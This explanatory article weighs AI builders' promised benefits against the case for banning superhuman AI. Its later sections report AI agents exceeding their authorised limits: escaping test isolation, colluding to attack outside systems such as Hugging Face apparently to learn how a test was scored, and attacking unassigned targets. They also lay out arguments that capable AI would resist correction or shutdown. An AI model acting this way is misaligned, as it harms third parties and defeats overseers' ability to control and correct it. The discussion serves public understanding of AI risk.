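# Is more capable AI worth the disruption? The promised benefits and the public case against superhuman AI

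## The question and its terms

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can do many kinds of task, whereas older programs did one. The same system can draft a letter of complaint, explain a blood test, write computer code or plan a week of meals. Most people use it through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. About half of US adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly one in four use them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). Pew changed the wording of its question in between, so the size of the rise is approximate. Yet 40% of the 5,119 adults in the same survey expected AI to make society worse, as The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) noted.

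The companies that build AI chatbots give the public grounds for both hope and alarm, often in the same document. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He then listed the risks of people losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ended its 30 November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, with a pledge that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control by building it.

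AI companies, their critics, economists and a growing number of legislators disagree about whether more capable AI is worth the disruption. The companies promise ordinary people better health, more wealth and more free time. Critics reply that these promises are vague, or that safer technology could deliver the same benefits, and that the disruption would be too great.

### What "superhuman" means

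Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superhuman in this sense, because it can only play chess.

Nobody has fixed how much "greatly" is or how many tasks make "nearly all", which matters once lawmakers want to ban superhuman AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which names several precursors of superintelligence. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If that is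 right, the bill would also ban some of the AI that people have now. OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity, a statistical measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. But a perplexity score does not show where a system overtakes people, so somebody would still have to choose the number.

### From the pause letter to the calls of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories, more than 31,000 by the institute's count, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If the laboratories would not, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would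 use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The signatories wanted researchers to make current AI systems more accurate and trustworthy, and did not ask anyone to give those systems up. They proposed "a long AI summer" in which people would enjoy the rewards while society adapted. They cited human cloning and changes to the human germline as precedents for society holding back.

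The pause did not happen. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others thought the letter was sensational and distracted from harms AI was already causing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it lacked technical detail about where to pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI risk for two decades, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt.

Later appeals went further. The Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) called for a prohibition on superhuman AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) opposed replacing people with AI in ever more roles. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the closed environments where the company was running them and attacked outside computers. Calls to slow down soon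 followed. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported a push for a legal ban in both Britain and the United States by September. By then, Amodei was also asking the industry to slow its capability gains. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* covered that decision together with OpenAI's statement of the same day.

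### How capable the systems are in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long a human tester needs for the same work. It published its newest measurement on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to figures from The Information cited in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Progress is strongest where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models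 design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In mathematics, where computers can check proofs, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced, also on 20 November, that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had stood since 1859. The proof runs to some 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for verifying proofs, and the nonprofit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard remarked in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the proof.

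A system that can do this and cannot design a usable test falls short of superhuman AI as defined above. Observers disagree about how quickly the gap is closing. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, probably mostly because its researchers now work with AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put the true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful before publication, so outsiders must take a good deal on trust. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from usage data released by OpenAI and Google that on messy, real research work the systems manage far shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply, and that the distance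 between forecast and reality is growing. Both findings may be true, since they concern different companies and METR itself warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real improvement.

### Three questions in one

"Is AI worth it?" can mean any of the following:

- Is today's AI worth having, compared with doing without it?
- Is the extra benefit of a more capable system greater than its extra cost, given the systems that already exist? (This is the next-step question.)
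- Should anyone build superhuman AI at all?

A hypothetical receptionist at a dental practice uses a free chatbot to put her father's hospital letters into plain language, and it once caught an unlawful clause in her tenancy agreement. She would be sorry to lose it. The next version may be able to ring patients, book appointments and argue with insurers, which is most of what the practice pays her for, but it may also speed up research into her father's illness. She can't tell which matters more, so she is unsure whether she wants it. She is against anyone building a superhuman system, one that neither her employer nor its own makers could overrule. She can consistently value the current chatbot, be unsure about the next version and oppose superhuman AI. An advocate who cites her fondness for the chatbot as support for superhuman AI misrepresents her, as does a critic who cites her fear of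 superhuman AI as proof that the chatbot does her no good.

An example shows why the next-step question needs its own answer. Suppose today's system brings her benefits worth $500 a year and costs her $100 in money, trouble and worry, a net gain of $400. A more capable one would bring $560 of benefits and $200 of costs, a net gain of $360. The new system is still much better than nothing, but moving to it would leave her $40 a year worse off. In general, a step is worthwhile only if B₂ − B₁ is greater than C₂ − C₁, where B and C are the benefits and costs of the old system (1) and the new one (2), so a large B₂ is not enough to justify it.

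The baseline for "more capable" also changes over time. In March 2023 it was GPT-4, but chatbot users in 2026 already have more powerful systems. A society could therefore approve a series of modest steps and end up with superhuman AI without ever deciding to build it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks this framing is misleading. People used to ask him whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as though the odds were fixed. He replies that the odds depend on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and on how societies govern them, so how to build AI matters as much as whether to build it. This is a fair correction, since careful development and reckless development carry different risks, but it leaves open the question of whether to build AI. Amodei himself writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI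 safely, which concedes that some level of risk would be too high.

### Net gain, fair shares and consent

Even people who agree on the size of the gains and losses can disagree about whether more capable AI is worth the disruption, because they apply different standards. Economists often use the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do so. Roughly, this means that the change passes if the amounts of money it is worth to each person, counted as negative for losers, add up to more than zero.

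Suppose the businesses of a town switch to an AI translation service. Ten thousand customers gain $20 a year each, or $200,000 in total. Three translators lose work worth $50,000 a year each, or $150,000 in total. The customers could fully compensate the translators and still have $50,000 left, so the switch passes the compensation test even if the translators receive nothing.

That is only a net gain. Whether the distribution is fair depends on what happens next, such as whether the town taxes the customers' savings to support the translators. Consent is a separate question, because a fully compensated translator may still object that nobody asked whether she would give up her trade for money.

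The test has two weaknesses that bear on AI. It measures losses by what people would pay or accept, so it can give a rich person's convenience more weight than harm to a poor person, who has less money to offer. It also requires winners who can pay and losers who can collect after the change, and there would be none after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Builders and critics of advanced AI both want the public to have a say in its development, but they disagree about which decisions that should cover. The signatories of the 2023 letter wrote that decisions about advanced AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and they wanted public control over the very next model. OpenAI now holds that society must determine how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI in the meantime.

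### What disruption covers

In ordinary speech, "disruption" mostly means disruption to jobs. The easiest part to picture is displacement, the loss of a job or of paid tasks because a machine now does them. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter were concerned about more than pay, and asked, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" Daily life can also change for people whose jobs are safe. Employers expect faster work, offices replace clerks with chatbots, and a familiar voice on the telephone may be fake. Some of the disruption is local, because the data centres that run AI need land, water and a great deal of electricity, and people living nearby may have no use for the product.

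Shifts in power are harder to value in money. If a few firms or governments own the systems that do most of the valuable work, they gain power over everyone who used to do it. Workers lose the bargaining power they had because they were needed, and cash compensation would not restore it.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems that matter. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported a November 2026 post in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against a "handover" of society to AI. A handover can happen gradually, without any AI escaping, as people delegate one decision after another and lose the means of taking them back. A displaced worker may find another job and a town can refuse the next data centre, but people could not count on reversing a loss of control, because they would have lost the power to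 do so.

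## What its builders say ordinary people will gain

The people who build AI expect disruption too. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, Altman foresaw "whole classes of jobs going away" but predicted that the world would grow rich so quickly that it could consider policies it never could before.

The most detailed account of the gains is Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, about what could happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He also calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would be superhuman AI or very close to it, so the essay is mostly a case for building that rather than a somewhat better chatbot. He calls his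 predictions guesses and admits that all of them could be wrong.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in his July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence" that abundance would matter less to people than a superhuman assistant of their own, which would know their goals and help them get there. He contrasted this with rivals who, he said, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on a dole.

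### Cures, longer lives and faster science

Amodei's case for cures rests on the claim that biology is short of talent. He imagines AI as a virtual biologist that chooses the experiments, directs people or laboratory robots to run them, and invents new methods, rather than a program that only analyses biologists' data. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field, and that most of these discoveries are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

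He gives several reasons for thinking that more intelligence would lead to many more such discoveries. The same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Many also do not depend on one another, so scientists could pursue them at the same time. He concludes that powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. However, his examples are all successes, and they leave out discoveries that had to wait for an instrument or a long experiment.

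The results he expects include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cures for most mental illness, and a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths. He points out that cancer death rates have dropped by about 2% a year for decades, which would remove most cancer deaths within a century. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 87% in a hundred years and take about 148 years to fall by 95%. Reaching 95% within a century would require something better than the trend, such as the drugs he hopes for that stop a tumour very early.

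Amodei also suggests that the human lifespan could double to 150, since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. This is the weakest of his extrapolations, because the earlier rise came mostly from preventing the deaths of children, whereas the next would require slowing ageing. He acknowledges the difference, and adds that even if researchers succeeded within ten years, they might not know by then that they had.

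Altman claims more broadly that AI will speed up all of science, partly by speeding up research on AI. He writes that if researchers could do ten years' work in a year, or a month, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different".

### Cheaper goods, expert help and free time

In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Intelligence and energy go into almost everything people buy, so he expects the prices of many goods to eventually fall dramatically as both become cheaper. Robots that build other robots would lower prices further. But he also wrote that the prices of luxury goods and land may rise even more dramatically, which matters to anyone who rents. If a tenant spends half her income on rent, and the rent doubles while everything else becomes free, the rent increase takes all the money she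 saves.

His slogan for this is "intelligence too cheap to meter". Kirgis (2026) writes in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* that the phrase echoes earlier technological eras. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised electricity too cheap to meter in 1954, but utilities still meter household electricity.

Expert advice should become cheap because a model is easy to copy. A lawyer can advise only one client at a time, but a company that has trained a good legal model can run another copy for the cost of chips and power. Amodei imagines an AI that guides each person through the government's confusing rules and gets them everything they are legally owed. He also likes the idea of an AI coach that studies how someone deals with others and helps them do better.

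In *Abundant Intelligence* (September 2025), Altman suggested that 10 gigawatts of computing power, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, might let AI work out how to cure cancer, or how to tutor every student on earth. Nobody wants to choose between them, he wrote, "so let's go build". He gave no calculation for either claim. An AI can teach school algebra without being smarter than a Nobel laureate, so tutoring is a better argument for more data centres than for superhuman AI.

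Of the promised benefits, free time comes with the weakest explanation of how AI would deliver it. Altman can imagine a world in which people "have much more time to enjoy with our families", presumably because AI agents will do much of their work. *Thought Provoking*, from Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm that invested early in OpenAI, suggests that a three-day working week is possible with the right policies. But a worker who becomes twice as productive can work half the hours or produce twice as much, and the technology does not determine which. Altman also predicts that "expectations will go up, but capabilities will go up equally quickly", which sounds more like people working the same hours and producing more.

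### Which promises carry dates

| Promise | Who made it | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce | Altman, January 2025 | 2025 | Agents arrived; their effect on output is harder to establish |
| Systems that reach novel insights | Altman, June 2025 | 2026 | True at least in mathematics |
| Robots that do tasks in the real world | Altman, June 2025 | 2027 | Not yet due |
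| Cures for most diseases | Amodei, October 2024 | 2031–2036 | Not yet due |
| Anyone can command as much intellectual capacity as all the people of 2025 | Altman, February 2025 | 2035 | Not yet due |

Altman hedged each of his near-term predictions with "may" or "likely", which makes them hard to prove wrong. He predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights.

The date for the cures comes from Amodei's remark that on an "aggressive" timeline they would be 7 to 12 years away. His September 2026 forecast of five to ten years gives the same window, so the date has not slipped in two years. It depends on powerful AI arriving very soon. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is not sceptical about AI's power, put the chance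 of powerful AI arriving by the end of 2027 below 10% in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

No builder has put a date on cheaper goods, personal tutors or free time, which are the gains most people would notice first.

### What more intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei does not believe that a superhuman mind could transform the world overnight. Borrowing an idea from economics, he argues that a laboratory may gain little from more intelligence when it is short of something else it needs, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

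Time is the most common limit on what a more capable AI could do. Cells grow and animals age at their own speed, and many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last. Data can also be scarce. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and being cleverer would not help them much. Some systems are chaotic, so even enormous computing power can predict them only slightly further ahead. Physical laws set hard limits. Human rules and habits are also a constraint, including the law on clinical trials, which Amodei regards partly as needless delay and partly as something a well-behaved AI would respect.

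Each further increase in thinking speed saves less time if experiments take as long as before. Suppose a research project takes 12 years, of which people spend 7 thinking and designing and 5 waiting for experiments. With an AI that thinks s times faster, the project takes 5 + 7/s years. A tenfold speed-up cuts it to 5.7 years, a saving of 6.3 years. A hundredfold speed-up cuts it to 5.07 years, which saves only about another seven and a half months. However capable the AI is, the project can't take less than five years unless the waiting gets shorter.

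Amodei agrees that returns to intelligence diminish, but he thinks the limits will weaken over time. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, which would shorten the wait for results. It could also run hundreds of projects at once. He is therefore open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because each project would still have to wait for its experiments.

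### One disease, from laboratory to patient

Alzheimer's disease is on Amodei's list. Researchers must first find its cause, and AI could save the most time at this stage, perhaps decades, because a good idea can spare them many years of work on a bad one. They know that a protein called beta-amyloid is somehow involved, but they have had great trouble working out the details. Amodei thinks better measuring tools would solve the problem.

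Next, chemists look for a molecule that acts on the cause. AI already helps with this kind of work. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024. But as Amodei notes, AlphaFold does only one job, so some of the saving at this stage does not require general-purpose AI, let alone superhuman AI.

Tests on cells take days or weeks, and tests on animals take months or longer. AI can pick better experiments and run more of them in parallel, but researchers studying aging in mice still have to wait for the mice to age.

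Trials on people take years. Amodei argues that much of the delay comes from drugs that barely work, and the statistics support him. Suppose that 10 in every 100 untreated people in a three-year trial would develop dementia. To detect a drug that prevents a tenth of those cases, by the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 13,500 people on the drug and as many on a placebo. If the drug prevents nine-tenths of them, about 100 in each group are enough. A trial of a better drug can be far smaller, cheaper and quicker to recruit for, but it still takes three years because researchers have to wait to see who falls ill.

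Amodei's favourite precedent, the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, therefore transfers poorly to diseases such as Alzheimer's. Regulators cleared the vaccines in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. But a COVID-19 vaccine trial produces results quickly because people catch the virus within weeks, while Alzheimer's develops over many years. A biomarker, a measurable sign in the body that predicts the illness early, could shorten Alzheimer's trials by standing in for the illness. Amodei hopes to see one for ageing. Researchers would first have to show that the sign predicts the illness, which again means following people for years.

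After approval, the drug still has to reach patients. Amodei is fairly confident that it will in rich countries, where doctors generally use new medicines. He also warns that damage already done to the brain may be very hard to reverse. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's would not help the receptionist's father if he already has it.

### What waiting would cost

People who want to go faster argue that a pause in AI development would cause deaths. Suppose a disease kills a million people a year and a superhuman system would find the cure. If a pause delays the system and the cure by a year, a million people die who would have lived. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he called deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented a form of murder. One can reject that label and still accept that a pause would have real victims, even though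 nobody could identify them.

The number would depend on what researchers can do during the pause. In the 12-year project above, scientists who keep their tenfold speed-up finish in 5.7 years. If they never get the hundredfold system, they lose about seven and a half months, however long the pause lasts. The builders' best answer is that a weaker system might never produce the crucial idea, as biologists overlooked the use of CRISPR for 25 years. The pause would then delay treatment by its full length. The argument is therefore stronger for diseases that nobody understands than for those with a promising drug already awaiting its trial.

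It also assumes that the system works as intended and does not cause a catastrophe, a risk that needs weighing separately. Amodei evidently thinks some delay is worthwhile, since he wants the industry to slow down even though he expects AI to produce cures.

### Who will own the abundance

OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects several forecasts from inside the industry of very fast economic growth in rich countries. Amodei has suggested 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested 30% or more. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing at 10–15% doubles in five to seven.

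The builders expect ordinary people to share in AI's benefits because they have shared in growth before. Amodei points out that mobile phones began as a luxury but soon became so cheap that most people now own phones of similar quality. They spread through sub-Saharan Africa without charity. Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose benefits are so widespread that hardly anyone thinks about the companies that make it.

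Amodei is less sure about poor countries, and says leaving them behind would be a "terrible moral failure". He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20% a year. Sub-Saharan Africa now produces about $2,000 per person. At that growth rate, the figure would rise to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, ignoring population growth. He hopes this would bring the region to China's present level in five to ten years, but on these figures it would take the full ten.

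The main objection is that AI's builders describe how much there will be but say little about who will own it. People bought cheap phones with wages. In every earlier period of growth, the owners of machines needed workers, who could therefore bargain for a share. Amodei thinks this will hold for a while, because if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable and people will move into it. In the long run, he writes, AI will become so capable and cheap that this stops being true, and "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". People could then have free medical care and tutoring but no income to pay the rent.

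The economic policy site Tax Research UK replied to Amodei that if AI displaces workers without guaranteeing them another income, security and meaning, it will corrode society even if GDP rises. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* discusses lost jobs and the danger of concentrated power, so Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) is unfair to take its central thesis to be that AI is "all upside". Altman also warned in *Three Observations* that the balance between capital and labour "could easily get messed up".

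The builders see the problem, but they write less about solving it than they do about biology. Altman is open to giving everyone on earth a "compute budget", a personal allowance of AI, and thinks that just making AI as cheap as possible might be enough. In 2024 Amodei mentioned a universal basic income, which he expected to be only a small part of the solution, and an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. He said his discussion was short because of "a lack of clear answers".

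In January 2026, Amodei proposed that companies use AI to do new things more than to cut costs, that they might keep paying staff whose work has lost its value, and that governments tax progressively, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. He also held up Rockefeller and Carnegie as examples to his own industry, writing that its leaders "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power" (quoted by cyanbane in *soup of numbers and operations*). Apart from the taxes, these proposals rely on the generosity of the people who would own the AI. At Davos the same month, according to Chiang in *Read With Me*, Amodei said he worried about some 10 million people, mainly in Silicon Valley, whose economy might grow by 50% a year while cut off from everyone else's.

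Asking about ownership also assumes that the owners will be human, an assumption Growiec (2026) does not make in *On visions of a good future for humanity*. He considers how people might lose control of AI, either violently or so gradually that they notice too late. In the gradual case, AI would at first leave people free to decide the matters least important to its goals. He then asks what a good future could look like in a world that AI controls. Mowshowitz likewise worries less about a few people growing too rich than about AI systems acquiring wealth and the influence that goes with it.

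In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman proposes that developers first find a way to guarantee that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and keep any one person, company or country from holding too much of it. The sharing he promises depends on the first step, and he does not say how developers will complete it.

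## The case that superhuman AI could not be controlled and is not needed

Altman's plan for sharing superintelligence starts with a guarantee that AI systems will act on what people collectively want. His critics doubt that anyone can give that guarantee, and many of them think that people could get most of the promised benefits without building anything that needs it. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

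1. People would find it hard to correct or stop AI systems much more capable than themselves.
2. Nobody has shown how to keep control of such systems.
3. People could not undo a loss of control.
4. Safer technology can deliver most of the promised benefits.
5. So nobody should build superhuman AI now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rest their case on the first three premises. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the control of advanced AI for two decades, and Soares is its president. In a passage of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) quoted in Lawfare's review, they say that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the default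 outcome in their view. They hardly need the fourth premise, because the promised benefits would not matter if everyone died.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, defends all five steps. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that companies should build powerful tools but stop short of autonomous systems smarter than people. The fourth premise matters most to readers who think the danger is real but modest, since they will want to know how much they would give up under a ban.

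### Who signed the Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is the best-known demand based on this argument. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", lasting at least until a broad consensus of scientists expects developers to build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the project. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October. The institute now counts 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

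The signatories of the Statement include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. They do not all hold the same premises. In the press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Bengio addresses the second premise. He says that frontier AI could solve major global problems, and he wants scientists to work out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, says the Statement only demands adequate safety measures and is not a ban in the usual sense. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry call superintelligence unnecessary, which is the fourth premise. The Statement's demand does not include that premise, although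 the preamble says that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity".

Under this wording, governments could lift the ban if both conditions were met, but would not have to. The signatories do not say who would judge whether a consensus is broad enough. The definition also varies. The preamble describes systems that significantly outperform all people on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin says "most". A system that beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would be banned only under Hardin's definition.

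### Why a capable system might resist correction

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that an AI could resist human control without malice or a survival instinct. Companies want AI that can finish long, difficult jobs, and a system can only do that if it keeps working towards a goal when something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish already does this within a game, looking for another way to win whatever its opponent plays. MIRI argues that a far more capable system would treat people who tried to change its goal or switch it off as another obstacle, because either action would make the goal harder to reach.

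This could arise by accident. Suppose developers reward an agent only for finishing tasks. It finishes 90% of tasks when nobody interrupts it, but its operators interrupt and cancel one task in five, so it finishes 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% overall. An agent that found a way to avoid the interruptions would finish 90%, so the reward favours avoiding them.

Developers could prevent this if they could choose exactly what a system aims at. Yudkowsky and Soares say developers cannot, because they grow modern AI instead of designing it part by part. They expand on this in *Grown, Not Crafted*, a page on their book's website. Engineers choose a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the resulting goals or can yet reliably read them off the numbers. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which favoured people who ate well and gave them a taste for sugar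 and fat. That taste served people well until the invention of junk food. A trained system might likewise pursue something that coincided with good behaviour only in training.

Aguirre also worries about AI systems that obey. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he imagines a chief executive who relies on an AI adviser, as all her competitors do. Its advice is consistently good and comes faster than she can check it, so her job shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". This happens without any conflict between her and the AI. She and her rivals keep using it because any of them who stopped would fall behind.

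The leading companies hope to use each generation of AI to help control the next. Aguirre compares this to a fern that gets a first-grader to look after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Every handover might seem to go well, but General Motors would be unlikely to end up serving the fern.

### What the sceptics reply

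Some sceptics think the question of controlling superhuman AI will not arise. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot create superintelligent AI. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If they are right, a ban on superhuman AI would have little effect on those companies, since they could not build it anyway. Recent progress makes it harder to be sure they are right, though most of it is on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

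LeCun's other reply, made with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), is that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine would have no such drive unless somebody gave it one. This is a good answer to films about robot uprisings, but it does not answer MIRI's argument, because the agent in the example above avoids interruption without any wish to dominate.

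A different reply does address MIRI's mechanism. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), which Russell co-wrote, showed that a machine has a reason to accept shutdown if it is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the machine acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, and she switches it off when the action would be bad for her, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the machine does better by her standards when she can switch it off.

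That advantage disappears when the machine becomes certain of what she wants, and it can reverse if she often makes mistakes. Nobody has shown how to give a large language model lasting doubt about what she wants. The result therefore shows that MIRI's conclusion does not necessarily hold, but it does not refute the second premise, and Russell signed the Statement.

Other reviewers object to the book's evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book with such a title should be full of evidence. They have a stake in the answer, since they founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and write that critics accuse them of destroying the world. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to the book's use of thought experiments and says it defines intelligence in a way that assumes its conclusion. Asterisk's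 *More Was Possible* points out that the book's core story dates mostly from 2005 to 2008, long before chatbots.

These objections weaken the claim that disaster is nearly certain. No test of today's models could reassure Yudkowsky and Soares if they dismiss good behaviour on the grounds that a clever system would behave well until it could safely stop. But much of their argument was always about what would happen beyond the range of present tests, and the lack of evidence there also makes it hard to promise safety. MIRI notes that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it tests for.

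Even an uncontrolled system might not turn on people. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to look for outcomes other than conquest or extermination when all the agents involved are powerful. Rivals in nature often settle into a truce when fighting would hurt both sides, but people might have little to threaten a superhuman system with.

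### What the companies' own agents did in 2026

Until recently, both sides argued mostly from theory and laboratory tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how the test would be scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July.

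Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, some as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

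More capable models may also overstep more often. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for Astra, so its figure reflects what the model tends to do without the safeguards that apply in public use.

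These cases partly support the first premise, because agents ignored limits that stood between them and a better score, much as MIRI's account implies they would. They also show ordinary human error in configuring tests. The companies could still stop their agents once they knew what was happening, and none of the cases involved a system that people tried and failed to switch off.

### Whether people would get a second chance

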